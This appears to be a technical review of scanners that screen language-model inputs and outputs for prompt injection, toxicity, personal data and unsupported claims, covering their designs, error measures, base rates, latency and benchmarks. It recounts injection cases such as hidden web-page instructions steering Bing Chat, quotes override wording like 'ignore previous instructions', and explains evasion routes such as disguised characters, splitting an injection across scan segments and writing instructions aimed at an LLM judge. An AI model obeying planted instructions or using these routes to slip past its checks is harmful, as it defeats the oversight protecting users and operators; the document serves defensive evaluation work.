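# Scanners for prompt injection, toxicity, personal data and ungrounded claims: how accurate they are and how text evades them

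## What the scanners look for and how their errors are counted

A scanner is a program that reads text going into or coming out of a large language model, then passes it, blocks it, redacts part of it or flags it for someone to review. Vendors and researchers also call scanners guardrails, shields, filters or detectors. Developers of chatbots, coding assistants and email agents like scanners partly because they are easy to add. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can put one in front of an existing model without retraining or changing it.

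Four kinds of scanner are common, and a shop's customer-service assistant could use all of them. A prompt-injection scanner looks for text meant to make the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user, such as a command to the assistant hidden in a product review. A toxicity scanner classifies text as abusive or otherwise harmful under a stated policy, and would flag a customer's threat against an employee. A personal-data scanner finds details such as names, phone numbers and card numbers, and can replace a card number that a customer pastes into the chat with a placeholder before the text goes any further. A groundedness scanner checks whether given source documents support the claims in an answer, and would flag a promise of refunds within 60 days if the shop's policy allows only 30.

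A card number can leak or a refund period can come out wrong without anyone attacking the shop. When Microsoft announced a set of these tools for its cloud customers, it listed prompt injection as a security risk and, separately, the concern that a system adds information the application's data sources don't support.

### Where the scanners sit

Scanners can check text at three points: the user's message, everything the application fetches on the user's behalf (web pages, emails, files and tool results, which are the results of calls to other software), and the model's output before anyone sees it or any program acts on it. Injection scanners belong at the first two points. Groundedness scanners belong at the last, because they check the model's answer. Toxicity and personal-data scanners make sense at all three.

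Products differ in which points they cover. Microsoft scans the user's input for what it calls user prompt attacks, and scans both the user's input and tool responses for document attacks. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic design that checks only the user's input and the model's output. If an application with that design also had a document search, no scanner would check the documents.

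Scanners also do not always block what they flag. Developers can set Microsoft's scanner to block a request or only annotate it, and its response reports "detected" and "filtered" as separate values. A scanner in annotate mode can have a high detection rate without blocking any attacks.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The term prompt injection dates from 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was asked to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained an instruction to print a taunt instead. GPT-3 printed the taunt. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) argued that this was a security exploit and proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, a visitor to a website types part of a database command where a user name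 belongs, the website pastes that text into its own command, and the database runs it.

Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Willison hoped that language models would one day accept instructions and data separately too, but in an April 2023 update he judged this extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture. The model receives the developer's instructions and everyone else's words as one run of text. An injection scanner is used to make up for this lack of separation, and it has to infer from the wording alone which parts are meant as instructions.

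In a direct injection, the user types the hostile text. Within days of Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and users soon got it to reveal its instructions and issue threats. In an indirect injection, the hostile text is in content that the model retrieves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this version in *Not what you've signed up for*. The attacker never touches the application, and the victim is a user who asked for something ordinary, such as a summary of a page. They found that instructions on a web page, even ones invisible to human visitors, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat, which read pages through a browser sidebar.

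A jailbreak is a prompt that aims to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. People often confuse jailbreaks with injections, as Willison (2024) complained, and the two overlap in wording. But Jacob and colleagues note that a jailbreak need not subvert any application's instructions. An injection need not ask for anything that a model would normally refuse. For example, "Forward this email to the following address" is a legitimate instruction when it comes from the mailbox's owner, but an attack when it comes from a stranger's email.

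The right verdict can depend on where the text came from, which is one reason developers train scanners for one threat and leave out another. Meta's first Prompt Guard, an openly available scanner, had separate labels for injections and jailbreaks. According to *Prompt Guard 86M*, Microsoft's catalogue page for the scanner, it was meant to check third-party text for both risks but users' messages only for jailbreaks, since users are supposed to give the model instructions. Jacob and colleagues went further in their own training data and counted ordinary chat messages as harmless by definition, reasoning that users are unlikely to attack themselves. They also treat toxic content and breaches of a provider's rules as outside their scope. Protect AI states that it did not train the second version of its injection scanner to detect jailbreaks, so Hackett and colleagues did not test it on them.

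Even a single vendor can change its definition of injection. Meta dropped the separate injection label from *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the successor to the first Prompt Guard, because the objective was "too broad to be useful", according to the model card. The newer scanner flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not they are harmful or likely to work. The older scanner's catalogue page gave an example of an injection in which a planted request asks the model to recommend one product above all others. Such a request doesn't explicitly override anything, so the newer scanner may not be meant to catch it. A low score on a test set full of such requests would then reflect Meta's choice of target as much as the quality of the classifier.

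### The measures

Most of these scanners give each text a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. At a given threshold, every text in a labelled set falls into one of four groups: attacks the scanner flags (true positives, TP), attacks it misses (false negatives, FN), harmless texts it flags (false positives, FP) and harmless texts it passes (true negatives, TN). The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

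| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of attacks that the scanner flags |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of harmless texts that the scanner flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged texts that really are attacks |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | harmonic mean of precision and recall |

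For the other scanners, "attack" becomes a toxic message, a piece of personal data or an unsupported claim. F1 drops sharply when either precision or recall is low. For example, a scanner with 100% recall and 10% precision has an F1 of 0.18, whereas a plain average would give 0.55. F1 is calculated without true negatives.

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and flags more harmless text. To describe a scanner without committing to one threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and report the area under it:

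area under the ROC curve = P(score of a random attack > score of a random harmless text) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

A value of 1 means that every attack outscores every harmless text, and 0.5 is what random scores would give.

The area under the curve covers the whole range of false-positive rates, but most are too high for practical use. For example, nobody would run a scanner that blocked 30% of legitimate requests. Meta's own figures for detecting jailbreaks in English show how misleading the area can be. On its private benchmark, the first Prompt Guard had a nearly perfect area of 0.987, but caught only 21.2% of attacks at a threshold where it flagged 1% of harmless text. The second version's area was only about 0.01 higher, at 0.998, but it caught 97.5% of attacks at the same false-positive rate. The detection rate at a low, stated false-positive rate is therefore a more useful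 measure for a scanner in use.

The threshold also has to be chosen without looking at the test data. For *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for injection scanners, Shire and Kim (2026) used the threshold that gave the best F1 on a separate validation set. When they trained the same model five times, changing only the random seed, this procedure picked thresholds from 0.01 to 0.904, while F1 on the test set barely changed. A score of 0.6 therefore doesn't have a fixed meaning even for one scanner, since it can be above the threshold after one training run and below it after another.

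The false-positive rate depends on which harmless texts are in the test set. A set of cookery questions, for example, would not reveal over-defense, which means flagging harmless text because it resembles an attack. This typically happens to text about security. The simplest model that Shire and Kim trained gave a score of 0.850 to a user's request for help writing instructions that would resist hijacking.

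### When attacks are rare

Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are attacks. A scanner that detects 90% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1% raises 900 true alarms. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, which adds 9,990 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 900 / 10,890, or about 8%. If the false-positive rate fell to 0.1% and the detection rate stayed the same, there would be 999 false alarms and precision would rise to about 47%.

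The same scanner looks quite different on a balanced test set, where half of the texts are attacks:

| | Half attacks, false-positive rate 1% | 0.1% attacks, false-positive rate 1% | 0.1% attacks, false-positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per 1,000,000 texts | 500,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True alarms | 450,000 | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% | 47.4% |
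| F1 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

The general rule, which Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use for their own calculations, is:

precision = (p × detection rate) / (p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

where p is the share of attacks in the traffic. With p at 0.1%, even a scanner that caught every single attack would only reach a precision of 9.1% if its false-positive rate stayed at 1%. Meta's two scanners make the same point. At this p, and with the detection rates from Meta's benchmark, the jump from 21.2% to 97.5% would lift precision from about 2% to about 9%. The missing precision has to come from fewer false alarms.

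Security researchers have long known about this. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the argument to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson on detecting intruders in computer networks, and thinks the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be. Jacob and colleagues apply the argument to injection scanners, calling it the "base rate problem", and so report detection at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, their scanner caught 65.3% of the injections in their benchmark, and Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 9.4%.

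Most published test sets are far from these proportions. In PIDS-Bench, 53% of the test texts are injections. Shire and Kim did calculate their best model's precision for rarer attacks. Its F1 on the test set was 0.988, but its precision would be 0.893 with one injection in ten texts, 0.431 with one in a hundred, and 0.070 with one in a thousand. Abbasi and colleagues looked at eleven evaluations of a related kind of detector, which checks the record of an agent's tool calls for signs that someone has hijacked the agent. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the eleven evaluations varied the share. One of the detectors they trained had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, but its precision was 0.076 when attacks made up 2% of sessions.

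*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on how injection detectors behave when attacks change, notes that detection rate and false-positive rate stay the same whatever the mix of attacks and harmless text, because each is measured on only one of the two groups. They are therefore the safer figures to carry over from a test set to a real system, but only if the harmless texts in the test resemble the real ones. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the share of difficult harmless sessions, precision moved from 0.076 to anywhere between 0.039 and 0.117.

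The 0.1% attack rate in the worked example is an assumption, and operators rarely know their own rate well. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which runs the same arithmetic for defences against impersonation and fraud, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. It also suggests checking only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up more of the traffic. If 1% of traffic were attacks, the scanner with the 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 47.6%. Groundedness scanners may be more precise than injection scanners because unsupported claims may be more common than attacks. If one answer in ten contained an unsupported claim, a scanner with the same error rates would have a precision of about 91%.

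Whether 8% is tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers. Many false alarms may be acceptable if each one only prompts a phone call before a large transfer, but when an alarm blocks a request, the user loses that request. Scanning a document in several parts raises the chance of a false alarm. Meta's scanner reads up to 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and Meta advises developers to split longer inputs into segments and scan each one. If each segment had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless document of 20 segments would trigger at least one about 18% of the time.

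### Passing the scanner is only half of an attack

The evasion rate is the share of altered attacks that the scanner passes as harmless. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal against the whole system, so the text must get past the scanner and also work on the model. If the scanner passes half of the altered attacks and the model acts on 30% of those, the attack success rate is 15%.

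Planted instructions often fail even when no scanner blocks them. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents handle office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while some tool results contain planted instructions. Abbasi and colleagues took recorded runs from it, all without any defence. The attack reached its goal in 2,294 of these runs and failed in 4,987, or about two thirds. The proportion depends heavily on the model. One version of GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the successes.

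Papers do not keep attack success and evasion apart. Hackett and colleagues report an "attack success rate" that is the share of altered prompts the scanner misclassifies as harmless, and Shire and Kim define attack success strictly as evasion of the detector. Both are evasion rates. An evasion rate is the right measure of a scanner alone, but it gives an upper limit on the damage from the tested texts, not an estimate of it. It also needs to be compared with the scanner's miss rate on unaltered attacks, since a scanner that already missed 30% of those will show a high evasion rate even when the alteration is clumsy.

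The evidence on scanners comes from several kinds of sources, which measure different things. Labelled test sets give detection and false-positive rates for the kinds of text that someone thought to include. Evasion experiments show how much a given class of alteration lowers detection, but not how other alterations would affect it. Studies of adaptive attackers, who change the text in response to the defense in place, come closer to showing what a determined opponent could achieve, though the results depend on the attacker's skill and budget. Experiments with instructions hidden in retrieved content usually run the whole system, so they can measure attack success, but only for one model and one set of tasks. Only reports from systems in use cover real traffic, and operators see what their scanners flagged but seldom learn what got through. Theoretical work can establish that no filter of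 a certain type catches every attack under stated assumptions, but it doesn't measure how often any particular product fails.

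## How injection and toxicity scanners reach a verdict

A scanner can be very simple. Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026), a tutorial for an open-source toolkit that Red Hat develops with NVIDIA, counts any function that returns a yes or no about a text as a guardrail, even a check on whether the text is longer than 100 characters. Most scanners for injection and toxicity use one of five designs. Keyword rules and small trained classifiers look only at the text, while language models used as classifiers can also read a written policy. The last two designs are used mainly to detect injection, and they examine how the text affects a model. One inspects the model's internal activity, and the other checks whether the text distracts a model from a dummy task.

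### Keyword and pattern rules

The oldest design is a list of forbidden words or phrases. Regular expressions, which describe patterns instead of fixed strings, let one rule cover many variants, such as any form of "ignore" followed within a few words by "instructions". LLM Guard, an open-source collection of scanners, had both kinds of rule. Protect AI, the company behind it, also added a scanner for invisible Unicode characters, which a model may still read. A rule works well here because the characters are either present or not.

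Rules need no training data and can check text of any length. They are also fast. Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a vendor's guide, allows less than 5 milliseconds for a pattern check. Developers can see exactly why a rule fired, which is much harder with a neural network.

Rules match wording without interpreting its meaning. A rule for an English phrase misses the same request in Spanish or in other words, and it flags a security course that quotes the phrase. Lists of toxic words have the same problem. They flag a slur in a news report about a hate crime just as they flag one aimed at the reader, and a politely worded threat may contain none of the listed words.

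Some rules use statistics instead of words. NeMo Guardrails has one that measures perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* states that the toolkit computes it with the large version of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model. For a text of n tokens, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it))

Random-looking strings have much higher perplexity than fluent English. Some automated attacks attach such strings to a request, so a perplexity threshold can catch these attacks. The threshold misses injections written in ordinary sentences, and it may falsely flag harmless text of a kind GPT-2 saw little of in training, such as text in an unusual language.

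### A toy classifier

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples how much each feature of a text should count, so nobody has to write the rules. In the simplest kind, logistic regression, each word has a weight. The classifier adds the weights of the words it finds to a fixed number called the bias. The sum, z, is called the logit, and a formula turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

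Suppose the bias is −3 and the weights are 2 for "ignore", 1.2 for "previous" and 1.5 for "instructions", while every other word has a weight of 0. A text with all three words has a logit of −3 + 2 + 1.2 + 1.5 = 1.7 and a score of about 0.85.

| Words in the text | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "ignore", "previous" and "instructions" | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| "ignore" and "instructions" | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| "previous" and "instructions" | −0.3 | 0.43 |
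| none of the three | −3 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags an attack that uses all three words, which scores 0.85. It also flags the harmless sentence "Please ignore the previous instructions in the manual, because page 12 has a misprint". That sentence gets the same score, so no threshold can separate the two. An attack that avoids all three words scores 0.05, so the classifier misses it.

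More training data would help a little. If the classifier were trained on many harmless sentences about misprints, it might learn a weight of −2 for "misprint", and the score of the sentence about the manual would drop to 0.43. But any attack that mentioned a misprint would also score lower. To do better, the classifier has to take into account how the words relate, including whose instructions the text is about and who is supposed to ignore them.

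### Small fine-tuned encoders

An encoder is a neural network that does some of this. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, and the network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Successive layers then adjust every vector in light of the others, so that "instructions" next to "manual" ends up with a different vector from "instructions" next to "assistant". The last layer takes a vector that summarises the whole passage and produces one logit for harmless (h) and one for attack (a). The score is then:

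score = e^a / (e^a + e^h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − h)))

This is the toy formula with a − h in place of z. Only the way the network arrives at the logits is different.

Protect AI and Meta both fine-tuned DeBERTa, a family of encoders from Microsoft, by continuing its training on labelled attacks and harmless texts. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists 22 public datasets by licence, and the company added injections compiled from academic papers, security competitions and users' suggestions. Outsiders can't inspect all of this data. When a user asked for more information in *Details of training dataset(s)*, a thread by timesler, Protect AI replied that it balances transparency with confidentiality. Meta combined open datasets of web text, ordinary prompts and known attacks with injections it had generated and attacks its testers had used on earlier versions.

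The published sizes of Protect AI's and Meta's scanners aren't directly comparable, because Meta counts only the backbone and leaves out the large table that turns tokens into vectors. PromptLayer's catalogue page *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists Protect AI's scanner at 184 million parameters, while Meta's two scanners are listed at 86 million and 22 million. Counted Meta's way, Protect AI's base model also has 86 million.

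Meta also changed the training objective for its second version. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for becoming ever more certain about the harmless examples it has seen, which can lead it to memorise what they look like. Meta therefore added a penalty based on energy. In the method Meta adapted, energy is −log(e^h + e^a), where h and a are the logits for harmless and attack, so it becomes strongly negative when either logit is large. A harmless text with logits of 8 for harmless and −2 for attack has an energy of about −8. With logits of 2 and −2, the energy is about −2, but the scanner still gives the text a 98% probability of being harmless. The penalty applies to harmless texts with strongly negative energy, so it favours the smaller logits in the second case. Meta credits this change for the large gain in detection at a 1% false-positive rate.

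PIGuard, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), is another DeBERTa scanner, and its training addresses the problem of the misprinted manual. The researchers ran a trained scanner on each token in its vocabulary separately and collected the tokens it flagged as attacks. They then had a language model write harmless sentences containing these tokens, added the sentences to the training data and trained the scanner again. In the toy example, this would mean finding that "ignore" has too much weight and adding more harmless sentences that contain it.

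Another approach takes less compute because it trains only a small classifier on the encoder's output, without changing the encoder. NVIDIA's toolkit does this with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its input is vectors from a general-purpose embedding model.

Toxicity encoders work in much the same way, but many have a separate output for each kind of abuse, such as insults and threats. Each output has its own logistic score, so the scores need not add up to 1. A message could score 0.9 for insult and 0.8 for threat. An operator could also set a stricter threshold for threats than for insults.

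Many products start with a threshold of 0.5. Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* uses it in its example code, and it is the default in F5's *Prompt Guard*, a component of a commercial gateway for AI traffic. The number has no special justification, and Shire and Kim's repeated training runs showed that the best threshold can change between runs. Examples in documentation tend to be too easy to show why the choice matters. In Meta's *Prompt Guard*, a greeting scores 0.001 and an obvious attempt to override instructions scores 1.000, so almost any threshold would separate them.

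An encoder of this kind receives only the passage, with no information about who wrote it, what the user asked for or what the developer's instructions are. Protect AI advises against running its scanner on system prompts because it produces false positives there, which is unsurprising since system prompts consist largely of the developer's instructions to the model. Protect AI's scanner also handles only English. Meta's smaller scanner is weaker in other languages because its base model has no multilingual version. According to *Prompt Guard 2*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, Meta's scanners can assess only prompts, not a model's answers.

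### Cutting long text into segments

Protect AI's example code and Meta's scanners read at most 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 English words. Many emails and most web pages are longer. Protect AI's code discards everything past that limit, so a developer who copied it without changes would scan only the start of a long document.

The usual solution is to scan the text in segments. A document of 1,300 tokens fits into three segments of 512, 512 and 276 tokens. But an injection that runs from token 500 to token 530 is split between the first two segments, and each part may look harmless alone. Overlapping segments fix this. If each segment repeats the last 128 tokens of the one before, the document needs four segments, and any passage of up to 128 tokens appears whole in at least one of them. F5's product uses overlapping segments for both prompts and answers.

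The scanner then combines the segment scores. DragonHPC's tool for running Meta's scanner on large computers takes the maximum, according to its documentation, *dragon.ai.inference.prompt guard utils.PromptGuard*. If four segments score 0.02, 0.03, 0.96 and 0.04, the document scores 0.96. The average would be 0.26, and a scanner with a threshold of 0.5 would let the document through. Averaging would let an attacker hide an injection by surrounding it with harmless text.

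Taking the maximum score makes a false alarm more likely with each additional segment, as in the earlier example of a 20-segment document. It also can't detect an attack whose parts are harmless separately and far apart in the document.

Protect AI's scanner can also check text one sentence at a time, which the company describes as more accurate but slower. A short injection stands out more when the scanner processes it alone than in the middle of 500 harmless tokens. But the scanner then works without the surrounding sentences, which may show that a suspicious sentence is a quotation.

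### Language models as classifiers

A language model can do the same job if a developer gives it the text and a description of what to look for. The prompt for Llama Guard, which Meta introduced in 2023, lists categories of harmful content and then gives the conversation. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories violated. For the first version, Meta fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 14,000 labelled prompts and answers.

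Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes two versions of the Llama Guard prompt. The version for checking a user's message must leave out the assistant's answer, while the version for checking an answer must also include the user's message as context. Without the question, the answer "Yes, two of those will do it" could be about batteries or a lethal dose of medicine.

The model outputs a word, but it first computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and the scanner can compare the logits for "safe" and "unsafe". The scanner in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) picks the label with the larger logit, which the paper notes is the same as using a fixed threshold of 0.5. Some software discards the scores. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for Llama Guard returns no numeric score, according to its page *Llama Guard*, so a developer who uses it can't move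 a threshold to trade missed violations for false alarms.

These scanners differ in how freely an operator can change the policy. Oblakov and colleagues describe Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard as using fixed sets of categories. Meta lets developers write custom categories into Llama Guard's prompt, but it trained the model on particular categories, so the model may not follow new ones as well. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, the operator supplies the whole policy in each request. The model reasons about the policy before giving a verdict, which adds time. A games forum and a school could use the same model with different rules about violent language, and either could change its rules without retraining the model.

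A general-purpose model can also act as a safety classifier without special training. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis made in partnership with NVIDIA, included two gpt-oss models given only a prompt to do this.

A language model's context window is usually much longer than an encoder's. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 or 120 billion, inherit windows of about 128,000 tokens from their base models, so they can read most documents without splitting them. They may still give some parts of the text more weight than others. Lek, Mălan and colleagues argue in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) that training a model to predict a single verdict token encourages it to rely on shortcuts. They gave four scanners a request involving credit card details, revealing it one word at a time. The phrase "credit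 card details" dominated the verdict, and moving it elsewhere in the sentence could reverse the decision.

Training data can discourage a scanner from judging text by its topic or spelling alone. Oblakov and colleagues trained a scanner with 0.6 billion parameters for Russian and English. Where they could, they paired harmful examples with harmless ones on the same topic, such as illegal drugs with pharmacology. They also disguised the spelling in both harmful and harmless examples, so that the scanner would not treat disguised spelling itself as a sign of harm. This only partly worked, since the scanner flagged 26.2% of harmless requests typed as if with the wrong keyboard layout, compared with 1.6% of those in normal spelling.

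Lek and colleagues changed the question instead. Their scanner, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them under the assumption that the text is unsafe, and again under the assumption that it is safe:

logit = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

If the two log probabilities were −210 and −213, the logit would be 3 and the score about 0.95. Every word now contributes to the verdict, because the model evaluates the whole text under both labels. If the probabilities were exact, a threshold on the score would give the highest possible detection rate for any chosen false-positive rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The model only has estimates, so this guarantee doesn't apply. The method also takes more computation, because the model has to reconstruct several randomly masked copies of the text under each label, whereas an ordinary scanner can stop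 after one token.

A language model used as a scanner can still check only the text it is given. Oblakov and colleagues explicitly exclude instructions in retrieved documents that never reach their scanner, and they test single turns, not attacks that develop over a long conversation. Because the scanner is also a language model reading hostile text, an attacker can try to write instructions aimed at it. *Performance Comparison of Early Prompt Injection Detection Solutions* (Gakh, 2024) mentions that practitioners already considered this design ineffective because it was so easy to evade, though they meant general models given a prompt, not models trained as scanners.

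OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a check that compares what an AI agent is about to do with what the user asked for, instead of judging the text. In its example, the user asks about the weather in Tokyo, the agent calls a weather tool for Tokyo, and the check returns a confidence of 0.1 that something is wrong, below the threshold of 0.7. Such a check can distinguish an email forwarded at the user's request from one forwarded because of instructions in a stranger's message, which a scanner that looks only at wording can't do. But if an injection only makes the agent write a slanted summary, there may be no suspicious action to find.

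### Inspecting activations and attention

The next type of scanner examines the activations of the model it protects. Activations are the vectors of intermediate results that each layer produces as the model processes text. If a document has given the model a new task, the activations may contain traces of that change before the model generates any output.

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) built a scanner called TaskTracker on this idea. It records the model's activations after the model reads the user's request, and again after it reads the retrieved document. It subtracts the first from the second, and a small classifier decides whether the difference looks like a change of task. The simplest version uses logistic regression, as in the toy example, but on activations instead of words. The researchers trained the classifier on a large set of documents, some clean and some with planted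 instructions, and did not need to retrain the protected model.

Attention Tracker, by Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), uses attention weights instead. At each layer, several components called attention heads determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. The researchers found that in certain heads, a successful injection pulls attention away from the original instruction and towards the planted one. Their scanner computes a focus score:

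focus score = average, over the selected heads, of the attention from the last token to the original instruction

The method flags an input if selected attention heads put too little of their attention on the original instruction. For example, the heads might put 40% of their attention there when a document is clean and 10% when it contains an injection, so a threshold of 25% would separate the two. The method doesn't require training a classifier, and a small set of examples is enough to choose the heads.

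Neither method adds a large new model, and both can read as much text as the protected model can. The extra delay is small if the serving software gives the scanner access to values the model already computes, but software built for speed often doesn't store attention weights. The main obstacle is that a company using someone else's model over the internet usually can't see its activations, so it would have to run an open model alongside it just for scanning. Switching to a new model also requires training a new classifier or choosing new attention heads.

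These scanners detect a change in the model's task, which is closer to the definition of an injection than suspicious wording is. But they can't tell whether the change was legitimate. For example, if a user asks an assistant to carry out the items on a to-do list, the list is supposed to give the model new tasks. The scanners also have little to detect when planted text contains only false information and no instructions.

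### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test gives a model a dummy task with a known correct answer, followed by the text to be scanned. Typically the task is to repeat a secret string and ignore everything after it. If the model repeats the string, the scanner passes the text. If it doesn't, something in the text has probably diverted the model from the task, and the scanner flags the text. The verdict is yes or no, with no threshold to adjust.

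The test works only if planted instructions can stop the model from repeating the secret string. If the model always ignored them, the scanner would never flag anything. DataSentinel, by Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), therefore trains the testing model to be more vulnerable to injection than normal. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, an algorithm searches for injections that leave the dummy task intact and would still work on the application. In the second, the testing model learns to omit the secret string when it reads such injections and to keep repeating it when it reads clean text. The added vulnerability does no harm because a separate model serves users.

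This method requires running a second language model over the whole input, though the model only has to generate a few tokens. How much text it can process depends on the model.

This kind of scanner misses any injection that doesn't disrupt the dummy task, and adaptive attacks have since evaded DataSentinel. It can also flag harmless text, because a recipe or a repair guide is full of instructions that might distract a model that follows instructions too readily. The test doesn't work for toxicity, since an insult wouldn't keep the model from repeating the secret string.

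### Latency, cost and combinations

Scanning a prompt makes the user wait longer, unless the scanner and the model run at the same time. Published timings vary widely, even for the same scanner.

| Scanner | Parameters | Time per check | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 22 million (backbone) | 19.3 ms | Meta, A100 GPU, 512 tokens |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 86 million (backbone) | 92.4 ms | Meta, A100 GPU, 512 tokens |
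| Protect AI's encoder, Amazon server without a GPU | 184 million | 213 ms, or 104 ms with ONNX | Protect AI, average, input length 384 |
| Protect AI's encoder, Amazon server with a GPU | 184 million | 81 ms, or 7.7 ms with ONNX | Protect AI, average, input length 384 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 14.3 ms | Oblakov and colleagues, median, one request at a time |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 37.2 ms | same |
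| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 152.7 ms | same |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 20.5 ms | same |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 63.2 ms | same |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 86.2 ms | same |

ONNX, a format for running trained models efficiently, made Protect AI's scanner about ten times faster on the GPU. Without ONNX, the same scanner took 421 ms on average on one Azure server. The setup can affect speed more than the size of the model does. Changing one setting slowed Oblakov and colleagues' own scanner from 14.3 ms to 32.8 ms, and in their comparison a scanner with 0.5 billion parameters was slower than one with 15 billion. Speed also depends on how many tokens a scanner generates, and theirs generates only one.

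Longer documents take more computation to scan. At Meta's 92.4 ms per segment, the larger scanner would take about 1.8 seconds to read a 20-segment document one segment at a time. Reading the segments in parallel is quicker but takes about the same total computation.

For this reason Splunk recommends a cascade, which runs the fastest checks first and slower ones only when necessary. Its rule of thumb is 15 to 50 ms for a trained classifier and 25 to 150 ms for a small language model acting as a judge. If a classifier takes 20 ms and sends one request in ten to a judge that takes 150 ms, the average delay is 35 ms, but requests that reach the judge wait 170 ms.

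A cascade can also make alarms more precise. The scanner in the earlier worked example raised 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones in a million requests. If a judge then confirmed 95% of the true alarms and only 10% of the false ones, 855 true and 999 false alarms would remain, and precision would rise from about 8% to about 46%. The detection rate would fall slightly, from 90% to 85.5%, because the judge would dismiss 45 true alarms. The judge also could not recover the 100 attacks that the first scanner missed, because it never receives them. The gain depends on the two scanners making different mistakes. If both react to the same trigger words, the judge will confirm many of the false alarms.

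Early toolkits were already mixing designs in 2023. According to LangChain's *Rebuff*, the Rebuff toolkit combined simple rules, a language model, a database of past attacks for spotting similar prompts, and canary tokens, which are markers hidden in a prompt that reveal a leak if they appear in the output. Vigil's code page, *Security scanner for LLM prompts*, describes a similar mix plus a trained classifier, but the tool's creator told Help Net Security, for *Vigil*, that he didn't expect people to use it directly in production. Both are now mainly of historical interest, and AppSec Santa, a review site for security tools, lists Rebuff's last release as January 2024. LLM Guard lasted longer, but Cankurt reports in *LLM Guard* that Protect AI no longer maintains the toolkit or its models on Hugging Face. Ben, a blogger at the vendor Grepture, dates the end of maintenance to July 2026. Developers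 can still download Protect AI's encoder, but probably no one will retrain it on new attacks.

Operators must also decide what happens when a scanner crashes or takes too long. Splunk advises blocking the text when a safety-critical check fails, such as the removal of personal data, and letting it through when a minor one fails, such as a check on tone. Letting text through when an injection scanner fails leaves the application without that protection during an outage, but blocking it can make the whole application unavailable.

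## Prompt-injection scanners on labelled test sets

Most of the evidence on injection scanners comes from fixed collections of texts labelled as attacks or harmless. Scanners often reach an F1 above 0.95 when the test texts come from the same sources as their training data. They do much worse when harmless texts resemble attacks, or when the attacks come from a source not in the training data.

### Harmless text about security

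PIDS-Bench is the most detailed test of over-defense so far. Its main collection has 35,000 texts: 27,093 for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for testing. Shire and Kim drew them from public datasets and added paraphrases by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model. They also built five stress sets:

- 1,472 harmless texts about security, system prompts or instructions
- 1,998 texts in altered formats, half of them attacks
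- 2,000 texts about medicine, law, finance and programming, half of them attacks
- 405 attacks with disguised characters
- 2,297 texts that represent six types of attack more evenly than the main test set

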